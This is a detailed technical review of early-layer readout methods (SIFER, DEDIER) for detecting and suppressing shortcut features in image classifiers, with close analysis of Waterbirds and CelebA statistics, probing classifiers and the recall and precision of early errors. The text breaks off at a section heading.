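# Early-layer readouts that reveal and suppress shortcut features in image classifiers

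## Shortcut features, network depth and the test datasets

A neural network that sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds will often label a landbird as a waterbird when the picture shows it over water. Nearly all the waterbirds in its training pictures had water in the background and nearly all the landbirds had land, so the network could get most answers right from the background alone. Researchers call the background a *shortcut feature*, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The bird itself is the *core feature*, which defines the label. Backgrounds are a common shortcut in ordinary photographs too. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) gives an example from ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train many classifiers, where the sides of freight cars tend to carry graffiti, so graffiti comes to predict "freight car".

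Two papers from 2023, both with authors at Google Research India, look for shortcuts in a network's early layers. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) introduced SIFER, which tries to erase shortcut features from the early layers so that later layers can learn better ones. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEDIER, a method for distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to match the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). DEDIER gives extra weight to the images that an early layer gets confidently wrong.

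A classifier passes a picture through a sequence of layers, and the "early" layers are those near the input. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces a score for each class. Both papers run their main image experiments on ResNet-18, a standard network with eighteen weighted layers: one convolution at the input, four stages of two blocks (two convolutions per block), and a linear layer at the end. Every block adds its input to its output, so what an early block computes can reach much later layers. Units in later stages respond to larger regions of the picture. Both methods attach a small extra classifier (an auxiliary head) at an early layer, such as the end of the first stage.

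### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the bird dataset, Waterbirds, to study this failure (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut each bird out of a photograph from a bird-species collection and pasted it onto a scene from a separate collection, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. An *aligned* example has a background that agrees with its label, and a *conflicting* example has a background that points to the wrong label.

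| Group | Background and label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 133 | 642 |

These are the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), and *ExMap* (2024) has the same four training figures. They agree with Sagawa and colleagues, who report 4,795 training images, a 95/5 split within each type of bird, and a smallest group of 56 waterbirds on land.

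The DEDIER paper almost certainly has both the bird and background labels of Waterbirds swapped. Tiwari and colleagues list 72.7% of the training pictures as waterbirds on water and 1.2% as landbirds on water, but these are the shares of landbirds on land and waterbirds on land. Their accuracy figures by group seem to have the same error. They report 82.1% average accuracy for SimKD, a rival distillation method. Weighting its four group accuracies by the test counts gives 86.6% under the printed labels and 82.2% with both labels swapped. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) makes the same mistake, listing 3,498 waterbirds on water. Readers of DEDIER's results by group should therefore swap both labels, so that its "waterbird, water" row becomes landbirds on land and its "waterbird, land" row becomes landbirds on water.

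Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the weights to minimise the average error over the training set. This objective does not penalise shortcuts. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures correctly, or 95%. On the test set, where Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, the same rule would score 50% overall and zero on landbirds over water.

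For this reason researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by splitting the test pictures by label and shortcut value. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a deeper relative of ResNet-18) on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. They weight that average by the groups' shares of the training set, which raises the average of a model that uses the background. The averages in the DEDIER paper match a plain average over the test pictures, so the two papers' averages are not comparable.

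### Simplicity bias

The same architecture can learn to recognise the bird. Sagawa and colleagues got it to 91.4% worst-group accuracy by using group labels for every training picture and minimising the loss on the worst group. Ordinary training gives much lower worst-group accuracy, and the usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions where more complex ones would also fit. Researchers first saw this bias as a benefit that helped explain why large networks do well on data they have not seen. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) credits one paper with turning attention to the harm it does.

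*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as that feature allows. This definition let the researchers control how simple a feature was. The simplest features need one piece, a single straight cut, while a 7-slab, in which two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, needs six.

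In their best-known test, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each stack a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Class one pairs a zero with a car and class two pairs a one with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. After training, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image, which breaks its link to the label, and measured how well the network still ranked the two classes (by AUC, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance). ResNet-50 stayed at 1.00 with the photograph half randomised but fell to 0.50 with the digit half randomised. The photographs were learnable, since GoogLeNet, another network they tested, scored 95.4% when trained on the photograph half alone. It too ignored that half when the digit was present.

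The bias persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In a synthetic dataset, one linear feature allowed 95% accuracy and several 7-slab features each allowed 100%. Small fully connected networks relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature from the data, the same networks learned the 7-slab features and reached 100%.

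It is less certain how far this carries over to real photographs. Shah and colleagues built their datasets so that the features differ sharply in simplicity, and they only conjecture that the result extends to other data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly criticises earlier measures of the bias because they all depend on carefully controlled datasets. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) challenges the digit-and-photograph result itself. It treats the leading components (the top ranks) of a trained network as its most important features, and reports that networks do generally attend to the photograph half. The randomisation result still stands, since the original predictions did depend on the digit alone, but the reanalysis suggests that a network can carry a feature that its output doesn't use. SIFER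 relies on something like this being true.

Reliance on shortcuts also depends on the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a network minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of its rule and one of the labels the rule gets wrong. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only when there are enough examples for the saving on errors to exceed the extra length. Their theory predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks did so on their partly synthetic benchmark.

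### The other datasets

Tiwari and Shenoy use two toy datasets to see which feature SIFER suppresses. In both, an experimenter can break the link between either feature and the label. Colored MNIST contains handwritten zeros in red and ones in green. Colour is the simple feature and shape the complex one, and both predict the label perfectly. CIFAR-MNIST is another name for the digit-and-photograph task, with the same pairing of classes.

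CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is the only dataset on which both SIFER and DEDIER report results. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. There are 162,770 training images: 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. Tiwari and Shenoy say that women make up more than 99% of the blond training images, but by these counts the share is 94%. Their figure may come from the share of blond men among all training images, which is 0.9%. Tiwari and colleagues mistakenly swap the figures for blond and non-blond women, listing 44.0% of the training set as blond women.

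CelebA's gender shortcut also predicts the label well in only one direction, unlike the Waterbirds background. About 98% of the men are not blond, so being a man is a very good predictor of not being blond. But three women in four are not blond either, so labelling every woman blond would usually be wrong. Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless class non-blond women as a conflicting group. Tiwari and Shenoy report that 0.8% of training examples are conflicting, which is only enough to cover the blond men, so the two papers use "conflicting" for different sets of pictures. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA is usually the accuracy on the 180 blond men in the test set, where one picture changes the score by more than half a percentage point.

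SIFER's remaining tests have no conflicting examples in training, so a method that gives more weight to such rare examples has none to use. BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) covers six human actions. Its training pictures pair each action with a setting, such as climbing with rock, and its test pictures show the same actions elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. Tiwari and Shenoy also use the animal subset of NICO, which has ten classes and ten contexts. Each class appears in seven contexts during training, and the validation and test sets add the other three.

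ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, and its labels correlate with image texture. It is used for training and for measuring ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A is the harder test, a hand-picked set of real photographs that ImageNet-trained models get wrong. Tiwari and Shenoy attribute those errors to reliance on colour and texture. DEDIER was tested on only two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and on two text datasets.

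### Early in training, early in the network, cheap to compute

Both methods justify looking at early layers by appeal to simplicity. This appeal combines the claims that a feature is simple, that it is learned early and that it is available in early layers, each of which could be true or false separately. Tiwari and Shenoy first assume that simple features are by definition "quickly learned, available early in the neural network stack". They then grant that simple, early-layer and early-learned features probably match less closely, and that writers often use the terms interchangeably for ease of exposition. Tiwari and colleagues also combine learning and depth when they describe spurious features "learned at earlier levels of a neural network".

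The timing claim is that a network learns the shortcut in its first passes over the training data and the core feature later, if at all. The Waterbirds figures are consistent with this. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one pass over the data (an epoch) and 60.0% after 300 epochs. But the training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, and a network that labelled every image a landbird would also get every waterbird over land wrong. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that one constructed shortcut label on Waterbirds was learned faster than the true label, while another, constructed differently, was learned more slowly, apparently because the landbird majority had itself become a shortcut. It also found that a shortcut is easier to learn when it correlates more strongly with the label,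 so the timing depends on the dataset as well as the feature. Sagawa and colleagues also started from a network already trained on other photographs, so their first epoch was not the beginning of its learning.

Researchers usually test whether a feature is present in an early layer by measuring its *decodability*. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on that layer's output to recover the feature, and report the classifier's accuracy. All the information a network could use is already in the pixels, so "present in an early layer" is meaningful only relative to a decoder of stated power. The test also needs a comparison with the core feature, because if both are equally easy to recover at the same depth, the early layer doesn't distinguish the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that shortcut learning was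 spread through the whole network, with the shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature.

There is no agreed unit for testing the claim that a shortcut takes less computation than the core feature. Shah and colleagues count linear pieces, Marty and colleagues measure description length, and one could also count layers or arithmetic operations. These measures can disagree. A 7-slab feature is complex by the count of linear pieces, yet networks with a single hidden layer learned it perfectly when no simpler feature was available, so a feature that is complex in this sense does not have to be deep. The evidence for simplicity bias also does not establish that real shortcuts take less computation. Shah and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, and CelebA is an awkward case for it because the shortcut is gender, the core feature is hair colour, and gender is not obviously easier to compute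 from a picture of a face.

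## How a classifier is attached to an early layer

Suppose ResNet-18 receives a Waterbirds picture of a landbird over water. At the network's usual input size, the picture is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The first convolution and a pooling step shrink the picture to 56 by 56 positions with 64 numbers (channels) at each, and the two blocks of stage 1 keep that size. Stage 1 therefore outputs about 200,000 numbers, called the network's *representation* of the picture at that depth.

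The computation then branches. On the main branch, stages 2 to 4 and the final linear layer turn the representation into the network's own probabilities for "waterbird" and "landbird". On the side branch, the auxiliary head turns the same 200,000 numbers into a separate pair of probabilities, the *early readout*. Tiwari and colleagues call the early layers *g* and the deeper layers *h*. For a picture *x*, the network's output is *h*(*g*(*x*)), and the early readout is the head's output for *g*(*x*). The head passes nothing to stages 2 to 4, so attaching it does not change the network's output.

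The simplest head is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear heads to every layer of several image classifiers. Each head computes softmax(*Wr* + *b*), where *r* is the representation, *W* and *b* are learned weights, and softmax converts one score per class into probabilities. For ResNet-50, they first averaged each channel over the grid. After stage 1 of ResNet-18, this would leave 64 numbers, so a two-class head would need 130 weights, compared with roughly 400,000 without the averaging. If the head gives the landbird picture a score of 2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", softmax turns these into 88% and 12%. The early readout then assigns a high probability to the wrong class, though the deeper layers may still classify the bird correctly.

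### Blocking the gradient

A network learns by calculating how a small change in each weight would change its error (the gradient) and then moving each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The head's error depends on its own weights and on those of stage 1, which produce its input, so training the head would also change stage 1 unless something prevents it. On Waterbirds, training could strengthen any stage 1 units that respond to water, because water helps the head predict the label. The readout would then partly measure changes caused by attaching the head.

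Tiwari and Shenoy stop the head's gradient where the head joins the network. Stage 1 still supplies the head's input, but the head's error never reaches stage 1's weights. They say they chose this so that the head learns from "already-available features" and does not "create or reinforce them in the main network". During ordinary training steps, SIFER adds the head's loss, multiplied by its own weight, to the network's loss. Because the gradient is stopped, that weight affects only how fast the head learns. Gradients from the head reach the early layers only in SIFER's separate erasing step, which uses a different loss.

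Alain and Bengio had blocked the gradient for the same reason. They compared their heads to thermometers placed around the network, and proposed drawing the connection with the electrical symbol for a diode, which lets current through in only one direction. Some auxiliary classifiers train the layers below them, including the auxiliary branch of the image classifier Inception v3. Alain and Bengio found that this branch's predictions were slightly ahead of the main branch's for part of training.

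In the DEDIER paper, Tiwari and colleagues do not say outright whether the student's early layers stay fixed while the head is trained. They train the head in a separate pass over the data after each epoch of training the student, and they call this training "the auxiliary network", which suggests that the early layers do stay fixed.

Even with the gradient blocked, the features the head uses don't necessarily come from the biased training data. Tiwari and Shenoy start their real-image experiments from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so its early layers carried a good deal of information about colour and texture before training on the biased images.

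### Position and size

The two papers use several kinds of extra classifier, and the differences matter when interpreting their results.

| Extra classifier | Structure | Predicts | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFER's auxiliary head | 1 to 9 ResNet blocks | task label | end of stage 1, 2 or 3 |
| DEDIER's auxiliary head, images | 1 ResNet block | task label | end of stage 1, 2 or 3 |
| DEDIER's auxiliary head, text | two-layer network | task label | end of an encoder layer |
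| DEDIER's diagnostic classifiers | linear | task label | each layer |
| SIFER's decodability test | linear | a named feature | each layer under test |

The layer a head is attached to limits the information it receives. ResNet-18's convolutions make each position in the output of stage 1 depend on a patch of at most 43 by 43 pixels. The patch grows to 99 by 99 after stage 2 and 211 by 211 after stage 3, which is nearly the whole image. A linear head on stage 1 averages over many small patches, so it can detect blue or rippled areas but gets little information about a bird's outline.

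The size of the head matters as much as its position. A ResNet block outputs another grid of channels, so a head made of blocks computes new features before a final linear step produces the class scores. Tiwari and Shenoy use both position and size to control the complexity of the features that the head can identify, and they tune both on validation data. A two-block head on stage 1 makes its prediction after four blocks of computation, the same number as a linear head at the end of stage 2.

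Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the property we are looking for holds when exactly one of them is 1 (the "exclusive or", or XOR). A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. A head with one hidden layer can get all four right by computing the XOR itself. Its perfect score would wrongly suggest that the property was already present in the layer, when the layer held only the two numbers needed to compute it. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses this contrast to define difficulty in one of its datasets, where the easy feature needs a single linear layer and the difficult one needs an XOR.

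A large enough head would do all the computation itself. ResNet-18 has eight blocks in total, and SIFER's search allowed heads of up to nine, so some of the allowed heads were deeper than the network they were attached to. This is not a problem for SIFER as a training method, which only needs a head that finds shortcuts. But it makes a successful head weaker evidence that the layer below had already computed the shortcut.

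Researchers who use such classifiers as measuring instruments mostly keep them linear for this reason. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) rejects more complex classifiers because it is hard to verify whether a good score comes from the representation or from the classifier. Alain and Bengio also favor linear classifiers because fitting one with a softmax is a convex problem. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the result reflects the layer rather than the head's starting weights, which is not guaranteed for a head made of ResNet blocks.

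Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews work on language models in which Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most complex classifier available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. This is a reasonable way to measure information but a poor way to find out how much computation the network has already done. Belinkov also describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same classifier again on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the score on the real labels. A classifier that does nearly as well on random labels is memorising. Linear classifiers tended to pass this check, while more complex ones tended to fail it. Neither the SIFER paper nor the DEDIER paper reports such a check for its block-based heads.

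The DEDIER paper's evidence that early readouts err on conflicting images comes from linear classifiers, but the method it justifies with this evidence uses a one-block head. The later summary by Tiwari and Shenoy (2024), in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, obscures this difference by describing the head as "a linear decoder, i.e., a small auxiliary neural network".

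### Predicting the label or a named feature

A head trained on the task label measures how useful a layer's features already are for the task. Alain and Bengio trained linear heads at the ends of the four stages of a ResNet-50 that sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes, and the heads had error rates of 88%, 76%, 51% and 31%. No layer adds information about the picture, so the error falls because the network rearranges the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Some of this rearrangement happens even without training. In a small network for handwritten digits whose weights were still random, the error of their linear heads fell from 8% to 2% with depth.

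The accuracy of such a head does not show which features it uses. On Waterbirds, a stage 1 head that classified 95% of the training pictures correctly might be using the background, the bird, or both. To test whether a particular feature is present, researchers need a classifier trained to predict that feature.

To test decodability, Tiwari and Shenoy fit the linear classifier to the frozen network's output on validation images and report its accuracy on test images. They label each image with the value of the feature being tested, so for shape in Colored MNIST the label is the digit, whatever its colour. They can follow a feature through the network by repeating this at different depths and points in training.

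The images used to fit the classifier affect which features it uses. In the Colored MNIST training set, colour is paired with shape, so a classifier fitted to recover shape could succeed with colour alone. Fitting on validation images avoids this only if they break the pairing of the two features. CelebA's validation images contain very few blond men, so a classifier fitted to hair colour on them may rely partly on gender.

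Accuracy also needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Based on the group sizes in the CelebA test set, always answering "not blond" would be right about 87% of the time, and always answering "woman" about 61%. An accuracy of 87% would therefore be no better than the baseline for hair colour but well above it for gender.

An untrained network provides another baseline. Hermann and Lampinen generated images that varied independently in shape, texture and colour, and fitted linear classifiers to frozen networks. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet (an older image classifier) and from an untrained ResNet-50, so a feature can be decodable without having been learned. When two features predicted the label equally well, training favoured the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network. The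 trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. Both Google papers cite this study as support for the view that simple features arise in early layers, but its main decoding results come from the upper layers.

### Decodable and used

A network can also encode a feature that doesn't affect its output. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the rest of the network computes 3*a*. If *b* is 1 for water and 0 for land, a linear classifier can recover the background from this layer with perfect accuracy, even though changing *b* never changes the network's prediction.

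Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-20 on images that place a simple digit above a harder picture, where the digit always agreed with the label. On test images whose halves disagreed, the network's predictions followed the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then fitted a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to the output of the last convolutional layer, using data in which the two halves were unrelated. It recovered the harder half with high accuracy when that half was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much less well when it was a CIFAR-10 photograph. Tiwari and Shenoy, who also pair digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, found the photograph partly decodable in the earlier layers of an ordinarily trained network and suppressed in the later ones.

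Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar gap on Waterbirds. They took an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on a version where every bird appeared on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when the background was replaced with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but it relied more on the background when one was present.

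*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) shows the same for texture and shape, using images that give one object the surface of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. When an ImageNet-trained AlexNet named either the shape or the texture correctly, it chose the shape only 37.5% of the time. Linear classifiers on its convolutional layers nevertheless recovered shape more accurately than texture (77.9% against 65.6%, with chance at 6.25%), so decodability alone would have wrongly suggested that AlexNet relied more on shape. In ResNet-50, which favoured texture more strongly, the corresponding accuracies were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

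*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, also warns that a representation can hold "leftover" information that later computation never uses. Whether a shortcut can be decoded is also weak evidence of whether the network still relies on it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks kept spurious features in their representations even after learning the core feature well.

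To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see how the output changes. Shah and colleagues did this at the input by randomising one half of each stacked image. Others change the representation itself, with results that differ, as Belinkov's review shows. Giulianelli and colleagues used a classifier's gradients to adjust a language model's representation of whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model then did better on test sentences about verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations, and found that removing a highly decodable property could reduce the model's performance only slightly.

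## Which images early readouts get wrong

An early readout that relies on the background will label a landbird over water as a waterbird, so its errors are a clue to the feature it uses. Tiwari and colleagues tested this idea in a small experiment before basing DEDIER on it. They trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch on Waterbirds and another for one epoch on CelebA. They then fitted a linear classifier to each layer's output to predict the task label, and compared its errors on the minority group with its errors on all other pictures.

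The classifiers at the earlier layers misclassified nearly every minority-group image in Waterbirds. Tiwari and colleagues report this as a *recall* of about 100%, the share of the minority group that appears among the errors. The error on this group was much lower at the final layer, although the network had made only one pass through the training data. CelebA showed the same pattern.

Even so, the final layer probably still misclassified many of these pictures, as the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues did after its first epoch. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023), which describes DeTT, the distillation method closest to DEDIER, reports that a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.8%. This comparison is rough because both results come from a network's own last layer, whereas Tiwari and colleagues fitted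 a new classifier at each depth.

### The confidence margin

The early readouts were also more confident when they were wrong about minority-group pictures. Tiwari and colleagues measure this with the *confidence margin*, the highest class probability minus the second highest. If a head assigns a landbird over water 88% for "waterbird" and 12% for "landbird", the margin is 76 percentage points.

With two classes, the top probability determines the margin, which rises from zero when that probability is 50% to 100 points when it is 100%. With three or more classes, the margin adds information. One of DEDIER's text datasets has three classes, where the probabilities could be 50%, 49% and 1%, or 50%, 25% and 25%. The top probability is 50% in both cases, but the margin is 1 point in the first and 25 points in the second.

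At each layer, Tiwari and colleagues averaged the margin over the misclassified images, separately for the minority group and for the rest. The minority group's average was higher, and the gap was larger in earlier layers. But the two groups' margins could still overlap a lot. For example, if the minority errors had margins spread evenly from 40 to 100 points and the other errors from 0 to 80, the averages would differ by 30 points, yet half of the other errors would fall within the minority group's range. Such overlap matters because, by the paper's estimate, the other errors greatly outnumber the minority ones.

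### Precision and the size of the flagged set

That estimate is a *precision* of roughly 10 to 20%, so only one or two in ten misclassified pictures belong to the worst group. Tiwari and colleagues say this is why DEDIER also uses the margin when it turns errors into weights. They don't tie the figure to a particular layer, dataset or point in training, so it may not describe the same readouts that had a recall of about 100%.

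Suppose the readout misclassifies all 240 conflicting pictures among the 4,795 in the Waterbirds training set. At a precision of 20%, it would misclassify 1,200 pictures in total, and at 10% it would misclassify 2,400. It would therefore flag between a quarter and a half of the training set.

A readout like this would be between 50% and 75% accurate, while labelling every bird a landbird gives 77%. It would label every waterbird over land as a landbird and every landbird over water as a waterbird, and it would also get at least 960 aligned pictures wrong. If those 960 were all landbirds over land, the readout would label 27% of landbirds over land as waterbirds, but none of the real waterbirds over land. There is no reason to expect this from a linear classifier trained on the correct labels.

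The figures make more sense if "worst group" means a single group. On Waterbirds that would be the 56 waterbirds over land, and a precision of 10 to 20% would then mean 280 to 560 errors, or 6 to 12% of the training set. The paper uses "worst group" and "minority group" interchangeably, so its wording doesn't make clear whether it means a single group.

CelebA supports the single-group reading, if the precision figure covers it too. The paper's two conflicting groups, blond men and non-blond women, make up 73,016 of CelebA's 162,770 training pictures, or 45%. A readout that got all of them wrong would have a precision of at least 45%, even if it got every other picture wrong too, so a precision of 10 to 20% would have to count only the blond men. In a later summary, Tiwari and Shenoy say models typically do worst on non-blond women, but the DEDIER paper's breakdown by group shows the teacher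 and all three distilled students doing worst on blond men.

Earlier work that used a single worst group found the same range of precision. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, then trained a second network with the training pictures the first had misclassified repeated many times. Their worst group was the one with the lowest test accuracy under ordinary training. The first network's errors had a recall of 87.5% and a precision of 19.1% for this group on Waterbirds, and 94.7% and 9.4% on CelebA.

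Tiwari and colleagues call their higher recall a substantial advantage over Liu and colleagues' method, which uses final-layer errors. If their precision figures also refer to one group, early readouts gain 12.5 points of recall on Waterbirds and about 5 on CelebA, with no clear gain in precision. The two experiments also stopped training at different times. Liu and colleagues usually trained their first network on Waterbirds for 50 epochs, a number they tuned using group labels on the validation set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

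### Three imaginary readouts

Recall and precision are easier to interpret when compared with the scores of readouts whose behaviour is known exactly. The table gives scores for three hypothetical readouts on the Waterbirds training set. The minority is defined as either all 240 images whose background conflicts with the bird type or only the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

| Imaginary readout | Pictures wrong | Recall, all conflicting | Precision, all conflicting | Recall, waterbirds over land | Precision, waterbirds over land |
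|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 240 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Always predicts "landbird" | 1,113 | 23% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Coin flip | about 2,400 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 1% |

If the minority means all the conflicting images, a recall near 100% rules out a readout that always gives the same answer and one that guesses at random. The low precision also rules out a readout that uses only the background, because such a readout never gets an aligned image wrong.

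If the minority means the waterbirds over land, recall is much less informative, because a readout that always predicts "landbird" gets all 56 pictures wrong, just as one that follows the background does. Only precision separates the two. It would be 5% for always predicting "landbird" and 23% for following the background alone. The reported precision is 10 to 20%, so the simplest explanation is a readout that mostly follows the background but leans towards "landbird". For example, a readout that got all 240 conflicting pictures wrong and also 40 of the 1,057 waterbirds over water would have a precision of 20%. If it got 320 of the waterbirds over water wrong, its precision would be 10%.

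The errors that Liu and colleagues collected are skewed in a similar way. Their published rates imply a set of about 257 pictures. About 136 were waterbirds over water, where the background points to the right answer, compared with 49 waterbirds over land and 69 landbirds over water. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. The waterbirds over water also helped their method, since removing them from the error set lowered the second network's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

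On CelebA, a recall near 100% on blond men is even weaker evidence of a shortcut. Most women in the training set are not blond, so the most accurate readout based only on gender would predict "not blond" for everyone. It would get every blond man wrong, with a precision of 5.7%, and so would a readout that ignored the image.

If the reported precision applies to CelebA, the readout made at most about 13,900 errors. The training set contains 24,267 blond people, so it must have labelled at least about 10,400 of them correctly. Almost all of those must be women, since the readout got nearly all the blond men wrong. In that case, it was picking up hair colour, or something correlated with it among women, but still failing on blond men.

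### What the margins add

The margin result rules out the constant answer even if the minority means only the waterbirds over land. A readout that ignored the picture and gave "landbird" its 77% share of the training set would have a margin of 54 points on every picture, so the groups would not differ. Random guessing would not produce a systematic difference either, so the readouts must have been responding to something in the pictures.

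A readout that used only the background would produce a gap like this through class imbalance alone. Of the 3,554 training pictures with a land background, 98.4% show landbirds, so a readout whose probabilities matched these frequencies would label a waterbird over land as a landbird with a margin of 97 points. Only 85.2% of the pictures with a water background show waterbirds, so it would mislabel a landbird over water with a margin of 70 points. Its errors on waterbirds over land would therefore be more confident, even though it relied on the background equally in both cases.

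A readout that leaned towards "landbird" would widen the gap. When it misclassified a waterbird over water, the background would still favour "waterbird", which would keep its confidence low. Over land, the background would also favour "landbird", so its confidence would be higher. The gap would then shrink in deeper layers if the bird itself became easier to decode there, since evidence of a waterbird would lower the readout's confidence in "landbird" for a waterbird over land. This explanation fits the reported pattern, but Tiwari and colleagues did not break down the margins in a way that would test it.

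### Explanations that remain open

A readout's errors show which feature dominates its predictions, but a weaker feature may also be present. Suppose a linear classifier adds 3 points to the "waterbird" score for water and subtracts 3 for land, then adds 1 for a waterbird's shape and subtracts 1 for a landbird's. It will get every conflicting picture wrong because the background outweighs the bird, even though it detects the shape perfectly. The errors can therefore have 100% recall for conflicting pictures even when the bird is fully decodable from the layer.

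The errors are also weak evidence of what the network depends on, because later layers need not rely on the same features as an early readout. Tiwari and Shenoy call confident early errors a "fairly strong, automated indicator" of a model's dependence on potentially spurious features. But in DEDIER's training run on Waterbirds, the early readout kept its highest error rates on the conflicting groups throughout training, while the student's final accuracies on conflicting and aligned pictures were close. The readout would therefore have kept flagging the background after the student's output had largely stopped following it.

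The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of layer depth from that of training time, because Tiwari and colleagues looked at early layers in a network that had barely begun training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that a network's final output early in training is enough to separate majority from minority groups if the majority is large enough.

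Conflicting pictures can also be found without an early layer or an early stage of training. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, blurred each training picture and flagged those whose predicted class changed. The idea is that the network classifies aligned pictures by a shared rule and memorises the conflicting ones individually, so blurring changes the memorised predictions more often. This flagged 71% of the landbirds over water and 70% of the waterbirds over land, compared with 7% of the landbirds over land and 3.5% of the waterbirds over water.

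Over both conflicting groups, this gives a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%, from 462 flagged images. Precision would be about 8% for waterbirds over land alone, so the figure depends heavily on the choice of minority group. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and did not compare the method with others under matched conditions. Early readouts may well have better recall, but the result shows that the information is not unique to early layers.

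### Where the network started

The network in the one-epoch experiment probably started from weights pretrained on ImageNet rather than random weights, though Tiwari and colleagues do not specify. Lee and Lee state that their ResNet-18 students started from ImageNet weights, and Tiwari and colleagues say that their own training approach is similar. The DEDIER paper's results for ordinary training also match Lee and Lee's to the decimal on all four datasets, including the standard deviations, so they almost certainly come from the same runs. Lee and Lee's tables contain the same swapped Waterbirds labels, so the DEDIER paper may have copied the error from them.

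The fall in error at the final layer also suggests that the network was pretrained on ImageNet. With a batch size of 128, one epoch on Waterbirds would update the weights only 38 times. That is unlikely to be enough for a network starting from random weights to learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but a network trained on ImageNet already has features for recognising birds. One epoch on CelebA is about 34 times longer, so training could have changed the network more in that half of the experiment.

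If the network did start from ImageNet weights, its first stage had probably changed little by the time Tiwari and colleagues fitted their classifiers. The early readouts would then mostly reflect features learned from ImageNet, as in SIFER's experiments on real images. Their errors would still help find conflicting pictures, because the classifier on top learned the link between background and label from the Waterbirds data. But the errors would be poor evidence that biased training had put the shortcut into the early layers. Fitting the same classifiers before the first epoch would show how much of the pattern was already there, but the DEDIER paper reports no such comparison.

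## How the feature sieve erases features from early layers

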